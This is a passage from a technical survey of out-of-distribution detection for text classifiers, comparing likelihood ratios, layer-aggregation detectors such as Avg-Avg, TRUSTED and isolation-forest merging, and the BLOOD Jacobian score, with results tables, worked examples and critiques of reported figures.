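If the base model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.12 in the short unknown text and 0.2 in the known post, the ratio is about 2.5 for the unknown text and close to zero for the post. With 20 Newsgroups as the known texts and SST-2 as the unknown ones, the likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.8%, which means it ranked almost every pair of known and unknown texts in the wrong order, while the ratio had an AUROC of 100%.

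The next table shows AUROC on assistant requests. Zhang and colleagues reran Podolskiy and colleagues' method on the same splits. For SNIPS, they withheld two intents, weather queries and restaurant bookings.

| Score | Uses class labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | No | 96.0% | 91.2% | 82.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B | No | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
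| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 13B | No | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, Podolskiy and colleagues | Yes | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The ratio did better than Mahalanobis distance on SNIPS but much worse on CLINC150, and the larger model didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are more informative when there are 150 classes. The style of the requests may also contribute, because fine-tuning fits the language model to the style of requests to this assistant, and the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are written in the same style.

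Short texts are another difficulty, because they have few tokens on which the two models' probabilities can differ. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 13% at distinguishing maths problems from general yes-or-no questions. Letting the model write an answer and computing the ratio for that answer, given the question, raised this to 75%. But with a model fine-tuned for law, the same procedure reached only 13% on those yes-or-no questions, while the ratio for the answer by itself reached 89%. An operator would need sample unknowns to know which version to use.

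*Trust The Typical* objects that the method requires too much computation and assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. A bank whose classifier has 110 million parameters would need to run each message through two models with billions of parameters. Mahalanobis distance uses a representation that the classifier already computes.

The assumption about the base model can fail on spam. Spammers misspell words on purpose to evade filters, so the base model also assigns their messages a low likelihood, and the ratio stays low. On a collection of SMS messages, with no spam in training, the plain likelihood from the 7-billion model had an AUROC of 96.0%, and the ratio only 86.6%. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, at 99.1% against 72.1%. Fine-tuning the base model on spam raised the ratio's AUROC on the SMS messages to 100%, but that requires examples of what the filter should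 reject.

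## Combining anomaly scores from every layer

A BERT or RoBERTa classifier computes a representation of a text in every layer, but the distances in the previous section mostly use only the last one. Some detectors average the representations from all layers and score the result. Others compute an anomaly score in each layer and merge the scores.

### What each layer encodes

Early layers of a transformer mostly encode surface features, such as a text's length and words. Middle layers encode more of the grammar, and late layers more of the meaning. Fine-tuning removes some of this information from the last layer, as the previous section described.

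Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) measured this loss in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the film reviews of SST-2 and trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties of a sentence from its representation. Classifiers that used the last layer's vector for the special token at the start of the text were 48.6% accurate on sentence length and 74.9% accurate at detecting swaps of two adjacent words. Classifiers that used an average over all tokens and layers were 91.3% and 88.4% accurate on the same tasks. Accuracy on the tense of the main verb rose much less, from 84.0% to 88.5%.

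An unknown text may therefore stand out only in a middle layer. For example, the last layer may group "Transfer me to a human" with requests to transfer money, while a middle layer still represents that the customer wants to be transferred to a person.

The most useful layer also depends on the unknown texts. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023) computed three anomaly scores in every layer of a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. The best layer varied between unknown datasets and was rarely the final layer. An operator would need sample unknown texts to find the best layer, and that layer might not suit other unknown texts.

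### Averaging the layers before scoring

Chen and colleagues' method, Avg-Avg, avoids the choice by using all the layers equally. It averages the token vectors in each layer, averages the results over the layers, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from this vector to the nearest class centre. For a text with *n* tokens and a network with *L* layers, the vector is

$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{\ell,j}(x)$$

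Suppose a network has two layers and a text has two tokens. If the token vectors are (2, 0) and (4, 2) in the first layer and (1, 3) and (1, 5) in the second, the layer averages are (3, 1) and (1, 4), and the final vector is (2, 2.5).

Chen and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on SST-2, IMDB, TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups, taking the unknown texts from datasets for other tasks. In the table, "unknown accepted" is again measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of known texts.

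| Vectors used | AUROC | Unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Special token, last layer | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| All tokens, last layer | 97.0% | 14.8% |
| Special token, all layers | 97.4% | 13.3% |
| All tokens, all layers (Avg-Avg) | 99.3% | 3.1% |

Averaging over tokens or layers alone helped a little, and averaging over both (Avg-Avg) helped much more. Avg-Avg raised average AUROC by 4.7 points with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, but by only 1.0 point with BERT.

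Using every layer seems to work almost as well as choosing the best ones. Chen and colleagues used the test data to find the best combination of layers in an SST-2 classifier. That combination used seven layers, and its AUROC was only 0.3 points higher than that of all twelve.

These tests mix new classes with new sources, so Chen and colleagues also tested the two kinds of shift separately. The table gives AUROC.

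| Known texts | Unknown texts | Main shift | Last layer | Avg-Avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB film reviews | Background | 69.9% | 97.6% |
| SST-2 | Product reviews | Background | 75.5% | 82.3% |
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | Semantic | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope requests | Semantic | 97.6% | 97.9% |

Avg-Avg hardly helped with new classes. Its large gains came on reviews with the same positive and negative labels as SST-2, and an open-set classifier should normally accept such reviews. Much of the 28-point gain on IMDB may come from length alone, because its reviews are far longer than those in SST-2 and the averaged vector preserves length well. On the product reviews, which are about as long as those in SST-2, the gain was 7 points.

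### TRUSTED and data depth

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo and colleagues proposed TRUSTED, another detector that averages the layers. They call the average a power mean with an exponent of 1, which is the ordinary mean. Instead of Mahalanobis distance, TRUSTED uses data depth, a family of statistics that measure how central a point is in a cloud of points. Depth extends the median, the most central value in a list, to data with many dimensions.

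TRUSTED uses the integrated rank-weighted depth:

1. Draw a random direction, and project the new text and the training texts of its predicted class onto it, so that each becomes a single number.
2. Find the share of training texts at or below the new text and the share above it, and keep the smaller share.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

For *K* random directions *u<sub>k</sub>* and the *n* training texts *x<sub>i</sub>* of the class, with averaged representations *h̄*, the depth is

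$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\Bigl\{\tfrac{1}{n}\#\{i: u_k\cdot \bar h(x_i)\le u_k\cdot \bar h(x)\},\; \tfrac{1}{n}\#\{i: u_k\cdot \bar h(x_i)> u_k\cdot \bar h(x)\}\Bigr\}$$

where # counts the training texts that meet the condition. TRUSTED rejects a text if its depth is below a threshold.

Suppose four balance requests lie at (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 3), and the two directions are horizontal and vertical. A message at (2.5, 2.5) has two requests on each side in both directions, so its depth is 0.5, the highest possible value. A message at (6, 2.5) has all four requests on its left. Its smaller share is 0 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, which gives a depth of 0.25.

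Depth uses ranks rather than distances, so moving the second message from (6, 2.5) to (60, 2.5) leaves its depth in these two directions unchanged. A single mislabelled training text far from the others also has little effect on depth. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, depth does not require a covariance matrix or assume a bell-shaped distribution for the class.

The drawback is that random directions do not favour the dimensions in which known texts vary least, where Podolskiy and colleagues found that out-of-scope requests stand out. Most random directions mix these dimensions with ones in which known texts vary much more, so depth may miss the difference.

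Colombo and colleagues compared depth with Mahalanobis distance across four known datasets, three networks and several stages of fine-tuning. The unknown texts again came from other datasets. The table gives average AUROC.

| Representation | Mahalanobis distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| All layers, joined end to end | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2% | 97.0% (TRUSTED) |

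TRUSTED beat last-layer Mahalanobis distance by 7.5 points on SST-2 but trailed it by 1.4 on TREC. Almost every method became worse at detection as fine-tuning continued, even though the classifiers had converged after about 3,000 steps.

Averaging the layers made Mahalanobis distance perform much worse here, but Avg-Avg found that averaging helped on the same four known datasets. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged representations don't follow the bell curve that Mahalanobis distance assumes. That cannot be the full explanation, because Avg-Avg makes the same assumption.

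The covariance matrix may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues estimated one matrix for all the classes, while Colombo and colleagues compared each text only with the distribution of its predicted class. In Chen and colleagues' version of 20 Newsgroups, a class has about 509 training texts on average, too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. Averaging the tokens may also matter. Neither paper tests these differences separately.

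### Scoring each layer before merging

Averaging representations can hide an anomaly that appears in only one layer. Darrin and colleagues therefore score every layer first. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure how far the text lies from each known class in each layer, for example by Mahalanobis distance. This gives a table with one row per layer and one column per class.
2. Build the same table for every training text, as a reference.
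3. For each class, compare the new text's column with the reference columns of that class's training texts. An anomaly detection algorithm turns the comparison into one number.
4. Take the smallest of these numbers and reject the text if it exceeds a threshold.

The last step uses the minimum because a known text should look normal for at least one class. Suppose "Transfer me to a human" has these distances in three of the layers:

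| Layer | Balance | Transfer | Lost card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 31 |
| 8 | 41 | 38 | 43 |
| 12 | 70 | 9 | 66 |

With a threshold of 15, the last layer alone would accept the message as a transfer request. But if real transfer requests have distances between 8 and 15 in all three layers, a column of (26, 38, 9) is unusual. If the other two columns are also unusual for their classes, the system rejects the message.

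One way to make the comparison is with an isolation forest, which builds many random trees from the reference columns of a class. Each tree repeatedly picks a layer and a cut-off at random, then splits the columns by whether their value at that layer is above or below the cut-off. Columns at the edge of the data end up alone after a few splits, while typical ones take many. A new column beyond the edge follows the same short paths, so a short average path across the trees indicates an anomaly.

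Darrin and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how densely points are packed around a given point with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. They reused Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and depth to compare columns. None of these algorithms needs examples of unknown texts.

### Results on MILTOOD-C

To test the combinations, Darrin and colleagues assembled MILTOOD-C, a benchmark of 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes. They trained six versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on each known dataset and took the unknown texts from another dataset in the same language, which gave about 180 pairs of datasets.

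This design favours far unknowns. It also includes background shifts, such as SST-2 against IMDB. At least one comparison is flawed because the benchmark includes two versions of TREC, one with 6 broad question types and one with 50 fine ones, and treats each as unknown to the other, although the questions are the same.

The table gives the average AUROC reported in the 2024 version of *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*. The last row shows the average an operator could get by knowing the best single layer for each pair.

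| How the layers are used | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92% | 92% | 66% |
| Representations averaged, then scored | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Scores averaged | 74% | 93% | 84% |
| Scores merged by isolation forest | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Scores merged by depth | 81% | 99% | 82% |
| Best single layer | 95% | 97% | 90% |

MSP and energy both scored 83%. The isolation forest was the only merging method that improved on the last layer for all three scores, though by just 2 points for Mahalanobis and cosine. Averaging the Mahalanobis distances lowered performance by 18 points.

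One likely reason is scale. If distances run into the thousands in one layer and the tens in another, the second layer barely affects the average. The isolation forest compares each value with typical values from the same layer, so differences in scale between layers do not affect its score.

Averaging can also work well. Chen and colleagues summed Mahalanobis distances over all the layers, which ranks texts the same way as averaging them, and got an AUROC of 98.5% with the special token and 99.1% with averaged tokens. In each layer, they used one covariance matrix for all classes, while Darrin and colleagues estimated one per class. CLINC150 has only 100 training requests per class, too few to estimate a separate matrix well for each. With known texts from CLINC150, Darrin and colleagues' last-layer Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 77%. Podolskiy and colleagues reached 98% with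 a shared matrix, even though they tested on out-of-scope requests, which should be harder to detect than texts from another dataset.

### Why TRUSTED fell from 97% to 74%

MILTOOD-C also includes TRUSTED's combination of averaged layers and depth, which scored 74% there and 97.0% in the TRUSTED paper. Harder datasets explain only part of the gap, because the score also fell on the four known datasets that both papers used.

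| Known texts | TRUSTED's own paper | MILTOOD-C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 98.4% | 87% |
| IMDB | 98.6% | 91% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 77% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 72% |

Averaging the layers doesn't explain the drop either. Depth in the last layer alone fell by even more, from 92.6% to 66%, so the two papers probably computed or used depth differently.

One difference is that TRUSTED uses the depth in the predicted class, while Darrin and colleagues take the minimum over all classes. Depth is high for typical texts, but they print it as an anomaly score without changing its sign. As printed, the minimum selects the class that the text fits worst. With 50 classes, almost any text lies outside at least one, so nearly every text would score 0 and AUROC would be about 50%. On TREC with 50 question types, they report exactly 50% for depth in the last layer and for depth after averaging the layers.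 A sign error would explain this, but the paper gives too little detail to confirm one. The 74% is therefore weak evidence against TRUSTED.

### Checking the 99%

The best result on MILTOOD-C, 99%, comes from using cosine similarity to score the text in each layer and data depth to merge the scores. Each layer's score is the text's similarity to its nearest training text of any class, so the table of scores shrinks to a single column with one number per layer.

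The difficulty is the reference set, which the paper defines as the scores of all the training texts, measured against those same texts. Every training text is then its own nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 1 in every layer, so with 12 layers, every reference column would be the same list of twelve ones.

Depth cannot rank texts against a reference set whose points are all identical. In any direction, the reference points project to the same number, so they all lie on one side of the new text and the smaller share is 0. Every text, known or unknown, therefore gets a depth of 0, so AUROC is 50%. An isolation forest also fails, because no cut-off can separate identical points.

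Merging by cosine similarity would still give varied scores, but they could rank texts in the wrong order. A text with a similarity of 0.5 in every layer would look perfectly familiar, because its list of similarities points in the same direction as the list of ones. A text with similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 in three layers would look slightly less familiar, although it is much closer to the training data in all three.

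The reported results therefore cannot come from the definition as written. Darrin and colleagues may have used reference texts held out from the training set, or skipped each text when searching for its own nearest neighbour. Either procedure would be sound, but they describe neither. A less favourable possibility is that some known test texts were also among the stored training texts. These would have a similarity of 1 in every layer and be very easy to recognise as known. But such an overlap should also have raised the last layer's score, which was only 92%.

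Mahalanobis distance can have the same problem when a class has few training texts. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 texts in 768 dimensions has no inverse. With the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, all 100 texts would be at a squared distance of exactly 99 from their centre, provided that none of them is redundant, so the reference columns would again be identical. The paper does not explain how these matrices were inverted.

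The detailed results raise further doubts:

- When cosine similarity was both the score and the merging method, AUROC was 100% in French, German and Spanish, with no variation between pairs of datasets. Those pairs include French film reviews and French product reviews.
- In English, merging cosine scores with an isolation forest gave between 82% and 95% when the paper grouped the results by known dataset, but between 41% and 54% when it grouped them by unknown dataset. Two groupings of the same results should have similar averages.
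- Last-layer Mahalanobis distance averaged about 80% over the nine English known datasets listed, not the 92% in the main results. The isolation forest averaged 93% on the same nine, so its advantage could be 13 points instead of 2.

The 2023 version includes a promise to publish the code, but the 2024 version does not. The 99% is not a reliable estimate of the method's performance until someone reproduces it with a clearly separate reference set. The more basic finding, that the last layer is often not the best, does not depend on the reference set.

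### Time and memory

All these detectors reuse representations the classifier already computed, so they need no second pass through a network. Darrin and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1 millisecond per text for the isolation forest, 0.6 for depth and 6 for Mahalanobis distance.

Memory is a bigger problem. A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions takes about 2.4 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. One shared matrix for each of 12 layers takes 28 megabytes, but a separate matrix for each layer and each class in CLINC150 would take about 4.2 gigabytes. Cosine similarity requires storing every layer's representations of all 15,000 training requests, which takes about 550 megabytes, and making 180,000 comparisons for each new request. Avg-Avg requires only one vector per class and one matrix.

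### Evidence from images

Earlier work on images tried to choose among layers. Darrin and colleagues describe two such methods. One finds the best layer on a validation set and then always uses it. The other draws a boundary around the known data in each layer and picks the layer with the most confident decision.

Darrin and colleagues concluded from experiments with a vision transformer that merging has little use for images, because the last layer already does very well, but their results were mixed. Merging Mahalanobis distances with an isolation forest beat the last layer on nine of ten unknown image collections. On photographs of house numbers, for example, it raised AUROC from 96.0% to 99.3%. On the tenth collection, CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC from 96.0% to 80.4%. The known images apparently came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of everyday objects, so CIFAR-10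 was probably the collection closest to them.

This resembles Avg-Avg's results on text, where earlier layers helped detect text from a new source but hardly helped detect new classes. Using every layer might therefore help a bank's classifier catch messages unlike any banking request, but probably wouldn't help it tell "freeze account" from "account blocked".

### Pooling tokens instead of layers

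A detector can also look for lost information within a single layer. *AP-OOD* calculates the weight of each token by attention pooling. For token vectors *z<sub>s</sub>* and a learned vector *w*, called a query, the pooled vector is

$$\bar z = \sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_s}}{\sum_{t} e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_t}}$$

The constant *β* controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that match the query. AP-OOD pools all the tokens in the training data in the same way, projects both pooled vectors onto *w* and squares the difference. It repeats this for many queries and adds up the results. If *β* is 0, all tokens have equal weight. If there are also as many queries as dimensions, the score becomes a Mahalanobis distance between averages.

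In the small example from the previous section, the known tokens are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unknown tokens are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With *w* = (1, 1) and *β* = 1, the known tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Their pooled vector is (0.96, 0.96), and its projection is 1.93. The unknown tokens each get a weight of 0.5, so their projection is 0. The training data as a whole also has a projection of 1.93, so the squared difference is 0 for known texts and about 3.7 for unknown texts.

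AP-OOD was tested on summarisation, translation and recordings of machines, but not on text classifiers. For a summariser of BBC news, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known texts, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of unknown texts from four other sources, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens. For English-to-French translation, the rate fell only from 80.5% to 75.3%. AP-OOD takes longer to compute than Mahalanobis distance but much less time than running the text through the encoder.

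## BLOOD and the change between layers

All the distance-based detectors described so far need the training texts, or at least class centres and a covariance matrix calculated from them. Someone who downloads a ready-made classifier often has neither, because people who share models in public libraries often give few details of their training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) proposed BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), which needs only the trained network. It measures how much each layer's output changes when the representation it receives changes slightly.

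### Black-box, white-box and open-box methods

Jelenić and colleagues group detectors by the access they require.

| Group | What the user needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The classifier's inputs and outputs | MSP, energy |
| White-box | The network's weights and architecture as well | BLOOD, repeated runs with dropout |
| Open-box | Training data, control over training, or sample unknowns | Mahalanobis distance, outlier exposure |

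By this definition OpenMax, DOC and ADB are open-box too. Energy is a borderline case because it needs the logits, and an online service may return only probabilities.

Even a white-box method needs examples to set its threshold, but they don't have to be training texts. A bank could use a few hundred unlabelled messages from its customers.

### Smoothness and the Jacobian

BLOOD is based on the idea that a network learns a natural progression from words and grammar to meaning, but only for texts like those it was trained on. The representations of unknown texts should therefore change less smoothly from layer to layer than those of known texts. Jelenić and colleagues expected the difference to be largest in the upper layers, which hold the features most specific to the task.

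In BLOOD, a transition between layers is smooth if a tiny change in one layer's vector makes little difference to the next layer's. The Jacobian matrix is a table of these rates of change. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*-th number in the next vector changes when the *j*-th number in the current one does. If the rows are (1, 2) and (0, 1), raising the second number by 0.01 raises the next layer's two numbers by about 0.02 and 0.01.

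For a transition from layer *l* to layer *l* + 1, the BLOOD score is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian *J*:

$$\phi_l(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{l+1,i}}{\partial h_{l,j}}\right)^2$$

The example matrix has a score of 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. A higher score means a sharper transition and suggests an unknown text. Jelenić and colleagues compute the score for the special token at the start of the text and use either the last transition alone or the average over all transitions.

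As Jelenić and colleagues define it, the last transition ends in the logits. If that step were just the linear head *Wh + b*, its Jacobian would be *W* for every text, so every text would get the same score. The standard heads for RoBERTa and ELECTRA avoid this because they contain an extra nonlinear layer. ResNet image classifiers end in a linear step, and in six of eight tests their last transition had an AUROC within one point of 50%. A constant Jacobian would explain those six results, but not the other two, which were 14% and 24%. Jelenić and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to training from scratch, which changes the lower layers more.

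### Estimating the score with random vectors

A Jacobian between two layers of 768 numbers has 589,824 entries, and computing them all takes 768 separate calculations, one per column. BLOOD estimates the sum from random vectors instead. It draws a vector *v* for the current layer and a vector *w* for the next, whose entries are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then computes

$$\left(w^{\top} J v\right)^2$$

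The product *Jv* is the change in the next layer when the current layer moves in the direction *v*, and *w* picks out part of that change. Expanding the square gives the squared entries of *J* plus products of different entries. These products average to zero over many draws, leaving the required sum.

The example matrix shows this exactly if every entry of *v* and *w* is either 1 or −1.

| *v* | *Jv* | *w* | Estimate |
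|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 16 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

Reversing all the signs in *v* or *w* does not change the square, so these four cases stand for all 16 combinations. Their average is 6, the true score.

In the experiments, Jelenić and colleagues drew the entries from a bell curve and averaged 50 pairs of vectors. The standard error is then between 20% and 40% of the true score, depending on the matrix, which is enough to reorder texts with similar scores. They note in their appendix that the squared length of *Jv*, without *w*, is a less noisy estimate. In the example, it is either 10 or 2, which also averages 6. Because the software already calculates *Jv* for the original estimate, this version should take no more computation.

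### Results on eight datasets

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model of similar size with a different pretraining task, on eight classification datasets. All unknown inputs came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied collection of mostly news sentences. The tables give AUROC in percent, averaged over five training runs. "Dropout" is the entropy of the average of 30 predictions made with dropout switched on. "Gradient" is the size of the loss gradient in the penultimate layer when the predicted class is treated as correct.

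For RoBERTa:

| Known texts (classes) | BLOOD, last | BLOOD, average | MSP | Energy | Dropout | Gradient | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 72.8 | 50.6 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| Subjectivity (2) | 74.7 | 52.0 | 74.6 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 93.5 |
| AGNews (4) | 62.0 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| TREC (6) | 95.3 | 69.6 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
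| Patent summaries (9) | 89.5 | 87.2 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 97.4 |
| Amazon reviews (12) | 93.2 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 98.4 |
| Film genres (15) | 85.2 | 88.2 | 75.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 74.3 | 95.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 72.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 76.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 92.5 |

For ELECTRA:

| Known texts (classes) | BLOOD, last | BLOOD, average | MSP | Energy | Dropout | Gradient | Mahalanobis |
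|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 78.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Subjectivity (2) | 77.4 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 81.6 |
| AGNews (4) | 80.3 | 65.7 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 86.1 |
| TREC (6) | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Patent summaries (9) | 96.7 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 76.8 | 98.3 |
| Amazon reviews (12) | 91.7 | 84.6 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 95.5 |
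| Film genres (15) | 90.6 | 80.5 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 93.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 82.5 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 76.0 | 89.1 |
| Average | 87.0 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 90.0 |

With ELECTRA, the last transition beat every black-box and white-box method on seven of the eight datasets. With RoBERTa, one of BLOOD's two versions was the best of these methods on five datasets, but which version was best varied, and a user without examples of unknown inputs could not tell which to choose. Energy did better on average with RoBERTa than either version, and it is much simpler to compute. Mahalanobis distance beat the last transition in 15 of the 16 tests, so BLOOD is mainly useful to people who cannot get the training data.

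BLOOD's results also vary between training runs. For RoBERTa on SST-2, the last transition's AUROC had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so its one-point lead over MSP is weak evidence that it performs better.

### Easier tasks and the effect of training

BLOOD's advantage over MSP was largest on the harder datasets. Jelenić and colleagues tested whether difficulty was the reason by reducing three of these datasets to two classes each and training new classifiers. The table gives AUROC with all classes, then with two.

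| Known texts | Model | BLOOD, last | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent summaries | RoBERTa | 89.5 → 79.7 | 70.2 → 89.7 |
| Patent summaries | ELECTRA | 96.7 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 93.2 |
| Amazon reviews | RoBERTa | 93.2 → 88.2 | 89.1 → 93.3 |
| Amazon reviews | ELECTRA | 91.7 → 90.7 | 87.7 → 96.2 |
| Film genres | RoBERTa | 85.2 → 84.8 | 75.0 → 78.1 |
| Film genres | ELECTRA | 90.6 → 91.4 | 73.8 → 88.0 |

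MSP improved in all six cases, probably because fewer known texts were ambiguous. BLOOD got worse in five of them, though by less than a point for RoBERTa on film genres.

Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to how fine-tuning changes the network. Suppose all texts start with a score of 6. On an easy task, training might smooth the transitions for known texts, lowering their score to 3, and leave unknown texts at 6. On a hard task, the network has to change more, which might also sharpen the transitions for unknown texts, raising their score to 12. The two groups would then be easier to separate.

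As evidence, they measured how far fine-tuning moved each text's representations, then calculated the chance that a random known text had moved farther than a random unknown one. For RoBERTa, this chance, averaged over the layers, was 67% to 91% on the four easier datasets and 34% to 56% on the four harder ones, where unknown texts moved about as much as known ones. The upper layers also changed most, which fits the better results from the last transition.

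The explanation fits ELECTRA less well. On the patent summaries, known texts moved farther than unknown ones 93% of the time with nine classes and 97% with two. Such a small increase hardly explains a 25-point fall in AUROC. On film genres the figure also rose, from 84% to 88%, but BLOOD improved slightly. Using fewer classes also reduced the training data, by about two thirds for the patents, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

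*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) describes JacHess, a training method that directly encourages smoothness by penalising large Jacobians in the intermediate layers, with the aim of making a model more robust. If the penalty also smooths the transitions between layers for unknown texts, it could weaken the signal that BLOOD relies on.

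### New classes in a familiar style

The One Billion Word sentences differ from most of the known texts in both source and subject. For the AGNews classifier, which sorts news into world, sports, business and technology, many of them may belong to one of the known classes. Jelenić and colleagues therefore also tested semantic shift and background shift separately. For semantic shift, they trained on the even-numbered newsgroups and withheld the odd-numbered ones. For background shift, they trained on SST-2's film reviews and used Yelp reviews as the unknown texts.

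| Shift | Model | BLOOD, last | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | RoBERTa | 61.6% | 69.5% | 69.4% | 72.0% |
| Semantic | ELECTRA | 62.5% | 63.2% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
| Background | RoBERTa | 62.7% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Background | ELECTRA | 59.4% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 39.3% |

The BLOOD paper concludes that BLOOD is better at detecting background shift than semantic shift. This is true only relative to other methods. BLOOD's own AUROC was about the same for both shifts, and with ELECTRA it was higher for semantic shift. The other methods did badly on Yelp because RoBERTa's confidence there was justified, with an F1 of 94.1 on the Yelp reviews compared with 87.7 on its own test set. BLOOD's lead on Yelp is therefore no advantage for open-set recognition.

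Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BLOOD responds to how the network encodes a text, while scores based on the output respond better to a new class. "Transfer me to a human" is a short request in ordinary words, like the requests in the bank's training data. The network may process it as smoothly as a request to transfer money, even though its class is new.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an independent replication, and its results support this concern. It included BLOOD's last transition among its baselines. The experiments used a smaller relative of RoBERTa with 82 million parameters. The unknown texts came from withheld classes or, for CLINC150, from its out-of-scope requests. The table gives AUROC.

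| Dataset | Known classes | BLOOD, last | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 25% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 50% | 71.9% | 79.5% | 80.4% | 73.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 75% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Banking77 | 25% | 73.9% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| Banking77 | 50% | 70.1% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| Banking77 | 75% | 69.7% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
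| CLINC150 | All | 87.1% | 96.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |

BLOOD came last in each of these seven tests. To catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, it had to flag 58% of the known ones, compared with 17% for MSP. It did better on AGNews, where it roughly matched MSP with three of the four topics known (86.2% against 86.1%) but scored lower with two (78.0% against 82.8%).

Gulati and colleagues did not test the average over layers, which had beaten the last transition by 11 points with RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups. But Banking77 is not an easy task, since it has 77 similar classes, and BLOOD still trailed MSP there by 14 to 20 points. A bank with a downloaded classifier would probably do better with MSP or energy, which also require less access to the model.

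### Later work on layer-to-layer change

Later detectors track how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, without using the Jacobian. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on arithmetic problems and compared its representations of these with those of other kinds of maths problem. After about the 20th of its 32 layers, the representations of known problems stabilised, while those of unknown problems kept changing.

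The TV Score is the average absolute change, from one layer to the next, in a text's Mahalanobis distance from the known texts. A text with distances of 30, 34 and 33 in three layers scores 2.5, while one with distances of 30, 50 and 25 scores 22.5. The method needs training data for every layer, so it lacks BLOOD's main advantage. It can also miss texts that are far from the known ones in every layer, because a text with a distance of 100 in all three layers would score 0 and appear familiar.

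The change in representation between layers may work better combined with other scores than on its own. In image models, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that this change provides evidence beyond the final representation and improves detection, but how much it helps depends on the architecture and the kind of shift.

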